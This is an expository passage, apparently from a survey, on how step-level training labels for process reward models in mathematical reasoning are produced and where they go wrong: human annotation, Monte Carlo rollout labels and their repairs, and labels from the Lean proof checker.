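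*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had six annotators judge 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people looked for errors in models' reasoning about puzzles. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), three annotators sorted steps by function, such as planning or verification, which tests whether people agree on what a step is for.

| Study | Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
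|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training solutions | First wrong step | 92% | 0.915 |
| Uesato and colleagues, correct answers | Whether every step is right | 87% | 0.34 |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Errors in steps | 91% | – |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Whether any step is wrong | 86% | – |
| Yeadon and colleagues | First wrong step | 43% | – |
| *AlphaDiana* | Function of a step | 63% | 0.47 |

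On the physics solutions, annotators agreed on whether there was an error about twice as often as they agreed on where it was. They agreed on the location 43% of the time, or 64% if answers one step apart count as agreement, so many of the disagreements were about neighbouring steps. Eighteen solutions is a small sample, but the gap between agreement on whether there was an error and agreement on its location is large.

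ProcessBench has the best evidence on difficulty. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more until three of them agreed. This is how often the first three agreed:

| Problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

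Agreement on faulty solutions is lower partly because annotators have more steps to choose from. These rates also exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. Across the whole benchmark, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of solutions. Counting the discarded solutions as disagreements lowers that figure to roughly 46% (0.66 × 0.7).

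PRM800K's quality checks compared labellers' labels with the researchers', so the 75% threshold doesn't measure how often labellers agreed with each other. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators judged proofs and other solutions that leading models wrote for recent Olympiad problems. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. The reviews probably improved the labels, but the paper gives no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how much disagreement the reviews resolved.

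### Why the labels go wrong

Some errors are slips. Uesato and colleagues inspected the work of annotators with low agreement rates and found that these annotators had typically made mistakes. They removed four of the 21 annotators, who had produced 21% of the training labels. In another case, an annotator marked a sound solution wrong because of a blank step before the answer. Slips can also make labels contradict the answer key. In fewer than 1% of cases, ProcessBench annotators approved every step of a solution whose final answer did not match the key, and Zheng and colleagues discarded those cases. Slips are mostly label noise, so extra annotators help. If three people each err independently 10% of the time on a yes-or-no verdict, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

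Voting helps much less when annotators follow different standards. Suppose a proof covers one case and then states "the other case is similar", which is true but takes some work to confirm. Under the PRM800K instructions, a labeller who needs pencil and paper to check the step marks it negative. Under the Hard2Verify rules, the annotator must work through the omitted argument and can approve the step if the argument holds. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a missing proof as an error unless it leads to a false claim. Each label can be correct under its own rules, but a PRM trained on a mixture of them would receive contradictory targets for the same kind of step.

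Annotators can also disagree about where one step ends and the next begins. Some of the models whose solutions appear in ProcessBench broke them into fragments, and others put several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model insert new breaks before annotation, which made the steps more uniform. No study here measures how much of the disagreement comes from the breaks. The breaks can't be the only cause, because the *AlphaDiana* annotators worked on fixed stretches of text and still agreed on a step's function only 63% of the time.

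Other steps are ambiguous even under a single set of rules. OpenAI's instructions include an example solution that lists powers of two to find a pattern in their last digits. The early powers count as positive, but the label should change to neutral once the solution is merely stalling. The instructions allow that change anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two careful labellers can label the same step differently. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a PRM on PRM800K, because they counted both positive and neutral labels as correct.

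Exploratory steps are harder to label. In the physics study, they caused more disagreement than any other issue raised in discussion. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. The annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* had instructions to lean towards marking an error in any uncertain case. This makes labels more consistent but also biases them, because more correct steps will be marked as errors.

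Fluent wording probably also misleads annotators, since a confident, well-organised step gives them less reason to check it. But the annotation studies above provide no direct evidence for this. The low kappa on solutions with correct answers could be due to fluent wording, but it could equally be due to errors that are hard to spot in any wording. A proper test would put the same mistake into polished and clumsy versions of a solution and compare how often annotators miss it.

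There is much better evidence that annotators' limited expertise is a problem. ProcessBench's annotators all had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and passed an exam. They still hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem themselves, which made their work slower and less accurate, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The labels then depend partly on those solutions, which can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

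Their final labels also relied heavily on the lead author, who combined the physicists' judgements with those of two language models and settled disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author's decisions determined the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a faulty argument. A PRM would be especially useful for catching such solutions, but their labels are among the least certain.

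### Labels for one model's mistakes

Even perfect labels cover only the solutions that someone chose to label. All of the solutions in PRM800K came from a single model, and the active selection narrowed the range further. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions reached a correct final answer, compared with only 13.2% in the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels.

A solution with a wrong step and a right answer passes the automatic check, so the selection rule would normally skip it. PRM800K therefore has relatively few examples of this kind of mistake, which is common on hard problems and which outcome labels also miss.

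Human labels on one model's solutions can still help a PRM judge other models' solutions. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K judged such solutions better than PRMs trained on automatic labels did. Its F1 fell from 62.6 on competition problems to 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Harder problems alone could explain that drop, so it doesn't show that the change of model caused it.

Hard2Verify gives stronger reason to worry about newer models. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier, but only 37.3 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify. This comparison is also confounded, because Hard2Verify's problems were harder, most required an open-ended argument instead of a short answer, and its annotators demanded full justification. The PRM was also trained on automatic labels, so its low score is not direct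 evidence about human labels.

In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from the same pool, then had each model check all the solutions. All three caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than mistakes by the other two. Errors can therefore become harder to find when the solver changes, even if the problems are similar. Labelling new models' solutions, as OpenAI did over ten rounds for new versions of its PRM, is the obvious remedy, but it adds a labelling cost for every new model.

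### Cost and work that annotators cannot follow

Labeling takes much longer for harder problems. A Hard2Verify solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review. The whole project took more than 500 hours for 1,860 step labels, or about 16 minutes per label. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take around 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. Grade-school solutions take far less time to label, but models now benefit much less from labels at that level.

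Even with enough funding, a project can get expert labels only if qualified people exist and have time. Yeadon and colleagues wanted physicists to label all 237 of their solutions, but had the resources for only 174. Hard2Verify annotators could consult the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. These tools help annotators check more than they could alone, but an annotator who relies on a language model's judgment may copy its errors into the labels.

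Uesato and colleagues saw a more basic limit, which is that people need to understand a step to label it. Outcome labels can train a system whose methods nobody understands, as long as people can measure the result. They give the example of computer chip layout, where power consumption and chip area are measurable, but labelling individual design decisions would require detailed expert knowledge. They argue that for process supervision to compete in such areas, people will need better training, expert help or assistance from AI.

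Until then, researchers can handle a step that annotators can't follow in two simple ways, both of which have drawbacks. They can discard the solution, as Zheng and colleagues did when annotators failed to agree, but this removes some of the hardest material from the dataset. Or they can label the step negative, as OpenAI did when a step took too long to check. This rewards models for explaining themselves clearly, which makes their reasoning easier to oversee, but it also penalises correct steps that no available annotator can understand. Such steps will become more common as models overtake the people who label their work.

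## Labels estimated from final answers

A program can easily check a final answer against a key, and it can use that check to label the steps that led to the answer. For each step, the program cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completed solutions reach the correct answer. Each sampled continuation is a *rollout*, and the model that writes it is the *completer*. Researchers call the resulting labels Monte Carlo labels, after the method of estimating a quantity by random sampling.

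Suppose the faulty apple solution stops after "12 − 5 = 8". One rollout may continue with 8 × 2 = 16 and fail. Another may write "wait, 12 − 5 is 7" and reach 14. If the $K$ rollouts end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, there are two common ways to turn them into a label:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

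If 2 of 8 rollouts reach 14, the soft label is 0.25. The hard label is 1, which is a *false positive label* because it marks a wrong step as correct. A *false negative label* marks a correct step as wrong, which happens when the completer can't finish a hard problem even from that step.

### Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

For the Math-Shepherd dataset, Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and accepted that this would introduce some noise. They used a 7-billion-parameter completer to generate eight rollouts per step, which gave them hard labels for about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

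They also labelled 160 steps from grade-school math solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added more rollouts, and they attributed the drop to false positives. A simpler method, which labels a step correct if its numbers match those in a step of the reference solution, agreed with the hand labels 75% of the time.

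The labels were useful for choosing among solutions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solution chosen by the Math-Shepherd PRM was correct for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for the most frequent answer. The Math-Shepherd PRM also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K, but this is weak evidence about label quality, because the Math-Shepherd dataset was four times as large and its solutions were more like the ones the PRMs scored in the test.

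The method takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of rollouts with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find only the first error. In their illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, so the search moves to the later steps. Half succeed after step 6 and none after step 7, so the algorithm marks step 7 as the first error. This search takes three tests, and the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

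OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for further errors. It gives priority to rollouts that failed from a promising start, using a score in which $c$ is the success rate at the starting point and $\ell$ is the rollout's length in tokens:

$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-c} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

OmegaPRM scores a failed rollout of 500 tokens at 0.84 if 90% of rollouts from the same point succeeded, and at 0.52 if only 20% did. It thus favours failures from points where most rollouts succeed, much as OpenAI preferred convincing wrong answers. A second term gives priority to starting points that the search has seldom visited. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step.

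The binary search assumes that rollouts always identify the half containing the error. If the completer repairs an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and can't return to that error.

In the headline result, Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which reached 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes with the OmegaPRM scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them instead with a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points.

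### What the label measures

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$P(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a step is labelled correct when at least one of eight rollouts reaches the right final answer, and each rollout has a 10% chance of doing so, the step has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, chance of being labelled correct. The label measures how likely the completer is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten is therefore as likely to be labelled correct as a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer finishes it only one time in ten.

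More rollouts don't solve this:

| Success chance per rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

As $K$ grows, the hard label approaches 1 for every step from which success is possible, including wrong steps that the completer occasionally repairs. The extra rollouts therefore replace label noise with label bias, which probably explains why agreement fell in Wang and colleagues' check. The soft label also converges as $K$ grows, but to 0.1 for both steps in the example.

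Requiring more successes before approving a step doesn't separate the two cases either, and it creates more false negatives. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba tried every threshold from one success in eight rollouts to seven. Results got worse as the threshold rose, so the team recommends approving a step if any rollout succeeds.

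Small error rates also add up over a long solution. Suppose all ten steps of a solution are correct and the completer succeeds 30% of the time from each. All eight rollouts from any one step have a 5.8% chance of failing, but a program that tests the steps in order has a 45% chance of reporting an error somewhere. The real figure would usually be lower, because the completer tends to succeed more often as a correct solution nears its end.

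Soft labels are noisy when they are estimated from few rollouts. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the label is about 0.18, so labels near 0.3 or 0.7 are not unusual. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a PRM trained to match such fractions may fit the sampling noise, and recommends treating the label as a count of successes out of $K$ trials. This addresses the noise, but the label still measures the chance of reaching the right final answer from a step rather than whether the step is correct.

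### Errors located too early or too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these problems on real solutions. They took the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench, ran eight rollouts per step with each of four small completers, and compared the first error implied by the rollouts with the one the annotators marked.

They also used 16 attempts per problem to estimate each completer's *self-confidence*. This is the share of correct answers when the completer solves the problem from scratch, not how sure the model sounds.

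When the rollouts placed the error too early, self-confidence was usually low. The completer couldn't finish the problem, so a correct step looked wrong. For the stronger Qwen completer, late placements were concentrated on problems that were easy for it, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only after more mistakes. For the Llama completer, late placements were spread more evenly. On problems with high self-confidence, the rollouts usually placed the error close to its true location, and large misses were rarer than small ones.

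Ding and colleagues measured a noise ratio in the labels of 56.2% with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both figures are far worse than the 14% disagreement in the Math-Shepherd check, though that check covered only steps from grade-school problems and evaluated single steps, not the location of the first error.

Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the difficulty of the problem. A completer that is too weak fails from every starting point, and one that is too strong recovers from every mistake. Luo and colleagues had already applied a similar idea by dropping questions that were too easy or too hard for their completer.

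A stronger completer therefore doesn't always produce better labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. F1 here combines precision and recall, as it usually does:

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
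| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

The smallest model has the best F1 and the largest does much worse, but this doesn't show that size is harmful, because the four best completers specialise in mathematics and the other three don't. Among the three general models, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters made little difference. It is safer to conclude that a larger completer doesn't guarantee better labels, and that none of these completers was very accurate.

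Wang and colleagues found instead that larger completers gave better labels. Their completers were Llama 2 models, which were much weaker. They probably missed the right answer after a correct step more often than they reached it after a wrong one, so extra ability mainly removed false negatives. Once a completer can solve most of the problems, further improvement mainly adds false positives.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, a PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave an incorrect step 88.9 out of 100. The problem was to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101 (= 3 × 7 × 13 × 37), and the step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37.

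### Rollouts compared with judges and annotators

The Qwen team trained otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. For two of them, the team used the same 860,000 solutions and changed only the labels. One set came from eight rollouts per step, and the other from a 72-billion-parameter language model that read each solution and judged its steps. A third PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks:

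| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors on ProcessBench, with less than a third of the data, and the one trained on rollout labels was the worst. The order reversed in best-of-8 selection, but there the three PRMs were within one percentage point of each other, and taking the most frequent answer beat them all with 66.2%. A fourth PRM, trained on the Math-Shepherd labels, came last on both tests, with 28.9 on ProcessBench and 64.3% in best-of-8 selection. The ProcessBench differences deserve more weight because they are much larger.

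The comparison between rollouts and the judge is more controlled, because both methods labeled the same solutions. The human labels belong to different solutions, which could explain part of their advantage. However, PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and the PRM trained on it still did best on the two Olympiad-level sets.

The results by difficulty fit the false-negative explanation, since a PRM that has learned to predict success will give low scores to correct steps on a problem that looks too hard to finish. On grade-school problems, the rollout-trained PRM had the highest F1 of all, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the human-label PRM. It accepted 54.4% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86.3% and the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%.

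Best-of-8 doesn't reveal this weakness, because a PRM can do well on it by giving high scores to solutions likely to reach the correct answer, without recognising wrong steps. The Qwen team tested for the weakness on ProcessBench solutions that have a correct final answer but contain a faulty step. Averaged over the four problem sets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

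Multiplying a PRM's scores makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But if each score is a forecast of the same final result, multiplying them counts the same information repeatedly, and the last forecast already covers the whole solution. The Qwen team found that using the last score worked clearly better for rollout-trained PRMs and worse for the others. The table uses products, so it probably understates how well the rollout-trained PRM can select answers.

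### Repairing the labels

The Qwen team's own remedy is *consensus filtering*. It keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge model name the same first error:

$$\text{keep the solution if } t_{\text{rollouts}} = t_{\text{judge}}$$

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and used those to train the PRMs it released. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. In best-of-8 it scored 67.6%, finally beating the method of taking the most frequent answer.

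That score of 73.5 is also well above the 61.2 that the judge model reached when prompted directly. So the filter did more than copy the judge, perhaps because the rollouts removed cases where the judge was wrong. As with human annotators, though, filtering probably drops the harder solutions, and it can't catch an error that the completer and the judge both miss.

Ding and colleagues wanted a repair that needs no larger model. They divide the soft label $c_t$ of step $t$ by the completer's self-confidence $s$ on the problem:

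$$\tilde{y}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{s},\, 1\right)$$

This can separate the two steps that looked identical earlier. Suppose both have a soft label of 0.1, but the completer solves the correct step's problem 10% of the time and the wrong step's problem 80% of the time. The correct step's new label is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the wrong step's is 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.13. The corrected label compares the completer's success rate after the step with its success rate from the start of the problem. It still fails for a wrong step that the completer always repairs, and it is unreliable when $s$ is close to zero.

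SCAN applies this correction only near the first step from which all rollouts fail, starting two steps before it, because late error locations tend to be off by a step or two. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. SCAN also drops faulty solutions to problems with low self-confidence, which it estimates from 64 or 128 attempts per problem. On ProcessBench, the whole procedure reduced the noise ratio from 56.2% to 19.1% with the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the Qwen completer. Some of that reduction probably comes from avoiding hard problems.

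The best PRM trained this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for PRM800K. Ding and colleagues describe this as a rise from 19.9, but that is the base model's score when prompted to find errors. A fairer measure of the repair is their experiment combining it with consensus filtering, where the score on 100,000 samples was 52.5 without the repair and 60.8 with it.

The same PRM is still weak on hard problems, accepting only 47.8% of the correct solutions from OlympiadBench, while the one trained on PRM800K accepted 87.3%. If the completer usually solves a problem, SCAN treats every step of a solution with a correct final answer as correct, without checking the steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such solutions stay in the training data.

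Xie and colleagues attack false positives more directly. A language model reads every successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects step $t$. If so, the rollout no longer counts as a success for that step:

$$y_t = \max_{j}\; \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]\,\big(1 - \text{Reflect}_{j,t}\big)$$

A rollout that writes "wait, 12 − 5 is 7" would therefore count as a failure for "12 − 5 = 8". If both successful rollouts in the apple example made this correction, the hard label would change from 1 to 0. The filter would miss a rollout that continued with 7 without mentioning the error.

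With a 7-billion-parameter model as the reader, this *reflection-aware correction* raised the F1 of every completer's labels. The general models that had done worst improved the most. The seven scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.698 before the correction and from 0.680 to 0.731 after it. Explicit self-correction therefore seems to account for most of the gap between completers. The corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones on about three steps in ten.

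To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues let the PRM revise its own training labels. After each round of training, any label that differs from the PRM's score $r_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$ is replaced by that score:

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a correct step has the label 0 and the PRM gives it 0.8, the label becomes 0.8. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds. Relabelling works when label errors are scattered, because the PRM learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions. It is unlikely to fix label bias, because a PRM that has learned a consistent mistake will give scores that match the mistaken labels.

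With the same 128,000 starting solutions, the PRM scored 30.4 on ProcessBench using plain rollout labels, 44.3 with the reflection-aware correction and 57.4 after relabelling. In best-of-8 selection with a 14-billion-parameter solver, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. Choosing the most frequent answer gave 75.8% accuracy, so on this test the repairs only recovered the accuracy lost to noisy labels. The final PRM also clearly marked the step that treats 481 as prime as an error, giving it a score of 35.8.

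### Soft or hard labels

Researchers disagree about whether to train on soft or hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference between them. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. The Qwen team found little difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after consensus filtering.

The Qwen team's explanation is that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction the PRM should learn. On unfiltered data, other errors hide this effect. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) defends soft labels, arguing that uncertain values near 0.5 influence training less. This is only partly true, because if a PRM scores a correct step at 0.95 and the label is 0.5, training pulls the score down.

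Soft labels are the natural target for a model that guides a search, because the search depends on the chance of success. For a model that has to find mistakes, the evidence favours hard labels, provided the worst errors in the labels are removed first.

### Measuring the change instead

Another response is to label a step by how much it changes the chance of success. *PRInTS* (2025) does this for models that search for information over many steps, subtracting the success rate of rollouts before a step from the rate after it. If the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.25 after "12 − 5 = 8", the label is −0.65. A correct step in a hard problem gets a label near zero, meaning little change, instead of a misleadingly low success rate. These labels have more sampling noise because each is the difference between two estimates.

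Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling by reading the model's probabilities for possible answers. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, first sample complete solutions to a problem and sort their answers into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$. After each step $i$, they compute the log-probability $I_i(y)$ that the model assigns to each answer $y$, and compare the best correct answer with the best wrong one:

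$$N_i = \max_{y \in C} I_i(y) - \max_{y \in W} I_i(y) \qquad\qquad G_i = N_i - N_0$$

$N_0$ is the value before any steps. A step gets the label 1 if $G_i$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the model initially gives 14 a probability of 0.2 and 16 a probability of 0.1. Then $N_0 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. After "3 × 4 = 12" the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the gain is 0.69. After "12 − 5 = 8" they are 0.05 and 0.6, and the gain is −3.18.

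Labelling this way took 110 million tokens, compared with 820 million for OmegaPRM and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd. The method also works for code, where unit tests determine which answers are correct. In best-of-K selection on mathematics, Python and database queries, Royer and colleagues' PRM outperformed the alternatives they tested. But they chose the threshold by how well the step labels, taken together, predicted whether the final answer was correct. Neither that check nor best-of-K selection shows whether the labels identify wrong steps.

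There is better evidence on that point from Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. Their label is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer $A$ minus the average rise for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

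Here $q$ is the question and $s_i$ is the step. The method uses four wrong answers, most of them sampled from the model. Compared with running eight rollouts per step on the same solutions, it took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench, which tests error detection, while the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 38.8. Labels for the first step were noisy because the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for that step alone raised the score to 60.7 and still took 70% less time than using them for every step.

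These methods need far fewer resources to produce labels, and Lee and colleagues' result suggests that the labels can also be better. But the methods still score a step by its effect on the answer. If the model is confident that the answer is 14 whatever the step contains, the mistake "12 − 5 = 8" will hardly change the model's probabilities, so the label will hardly reflect it.

All Monte Carlo labels need a correct answer to compare with. If the answer key is wrong, sound steps get low labels and steps that lead to the key's wrong answer get high ones. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to their training data, performance fell significantly, and they suspected that unsolvable problems and incorrect keys were the cause. Proofs usually have no answer key, so their labels have to come from checking the argument.

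## Labels from formal proof checkers

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. In Lean, the most widely used one in this line of work, the user states a theorem and proves it with a series of commands called *tactics*. Lean tracks the available facts and the remaining goals, and each tactic must change them in a way the rules of logic allow. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result and accepts the proof only if no goal is left.

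Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give a short example, a proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t:

| Sentence | Lean line |
|---|---|
| Squares are never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0 | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1 | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| So t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0 | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t² | `linarith [h1]` |

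`sq_nonneg` is a result in Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems. If the second line had 3t instead of 2t, the tactic `ring`, which checks algebraic identities, would fail there. Unless the kernel has a bug, a formal step that Lean accepts follows from what came before.

### The gap between a formal step and its sentence

Lean checks only the right-hand column. Its label is correct for the sentence only if the sentence and the Lean line mean the same thing, which Lean can't check.

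Sometimes a sentence's Lean translation is true even though the sentence is false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists conventions that can cause this, such as 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0. Lean would therefore accept that someone with 3 apples who gives away 5 has none left. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. The system verified one student's step only because both sides of an equation reduced to 0, which was not the student's reason. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalises results in statistical learning theory, describes a successful proof of a wrongly translated statement as its most dangerous kind of failure. It reports three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of AI review.

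The opposite error, where the sentence is sound but the Lean line fails, seems to be more common. Experts reviewed 137 student proofs that LeanSide had checked. LeanSide had reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs but had passed few wrong ones. Lean needs much smaller steps than people usually write, and LeanSide's prover couldn't always fill them in because it had to be fast and cheap to run.

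Translating from Lean into prose is also hard. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a model to translate Mathlib theorems and proofs into ordinary language, and experts rated 72% of a sample of the translations successful. Formal proofs often rely on lemmas that don't correspond to any concept a non-expert would recognise.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) splits a proof into small claims, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and uses the result only if a model judges the translation faithful. On 350 Olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict, including the location of any first error, for 285 with this system and 253 without it. Relaxing the faithfulness check lowered the number to 248, so Lean's verdicts didn't help without a strict check. Splitting the proof mattered more, since the system got only 213 right without it.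 If a proof argues from A to B and then from B to C, a Lean proof that A implies C doesn't show that either step is right.

### How LeanPRM labels a proof

LeanPRM, the dataset that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to avoid this gap by having one model write the prose and the Lean code together. It works like this:

1. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier subset, receives a theorem already stated in Lean. It writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence and a matching Lean line. It gets one attempt and never sees Lean's output.
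2. Lean compiles the formal proof. Because each line belongs to one sentence, a failure points to a single step.
3. A second model call reviews the result. If the proof compiled, the model checks that the prose matches the code. Otherwise, it decides whether the first failure is a mathematical error or only a syntax error, which it may try to patch once. It discards ill-posed theorems and proofs whose prose and code disagree.
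4. If the proof compiles, every step gets the label "correct". If not, the steps before the first failure are correct, and the failing step and all later ones are wrong.
5. Filters remove duplicates, prose that mentions Lean, and failures that belong to error classes with unreliable labels.

The model gets no feedback because feedback would lead it to fix its mistakes or give up, and the dataset has to include those mistakes. The procedure produced 10,634 proofs from about 17,800 theorems, with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error.

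One of the theorems says that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the kth powers of its divisors. The model tried n = 1:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Fix a bound N | Correct |
| Try n = 1 | Correct |
| Split the goal into two parts | Correct |
| Show that 1 is greater than N | Wrong |
| Show that 1 divides the sum for n = 1 | Wrong |

The proof could not succeed after step 2, but that step counts as correct because Lean allows an author to try any number. DeepMind's annotators, who looked for steps that the solver would have to undo, would probably have marked it as the first mistake. Step 5 is true but is labeled "wrong" only because it follows a failure. The labels therefore measure whether the proof so far is legal rather than whether it is likely to succeed.

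Another problem is that step 4 includes an admission that its claim may not hold and is the weak point of the argument. A filter removes proofs whose failing step is marked as wrong by words such as "invalid" or "unjustified", but it missed this one. A PRM could learn to look for such admissions instead of checking the mathematics.

### The audit

Some Lean failures are unrelated to the mathematics. In one proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n, the third step relied on the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line used the library lemma in a form that the installed Mathlib did not accept. If that proof had stayed in the dataset, the third step and the two after it would have had false negative labels.

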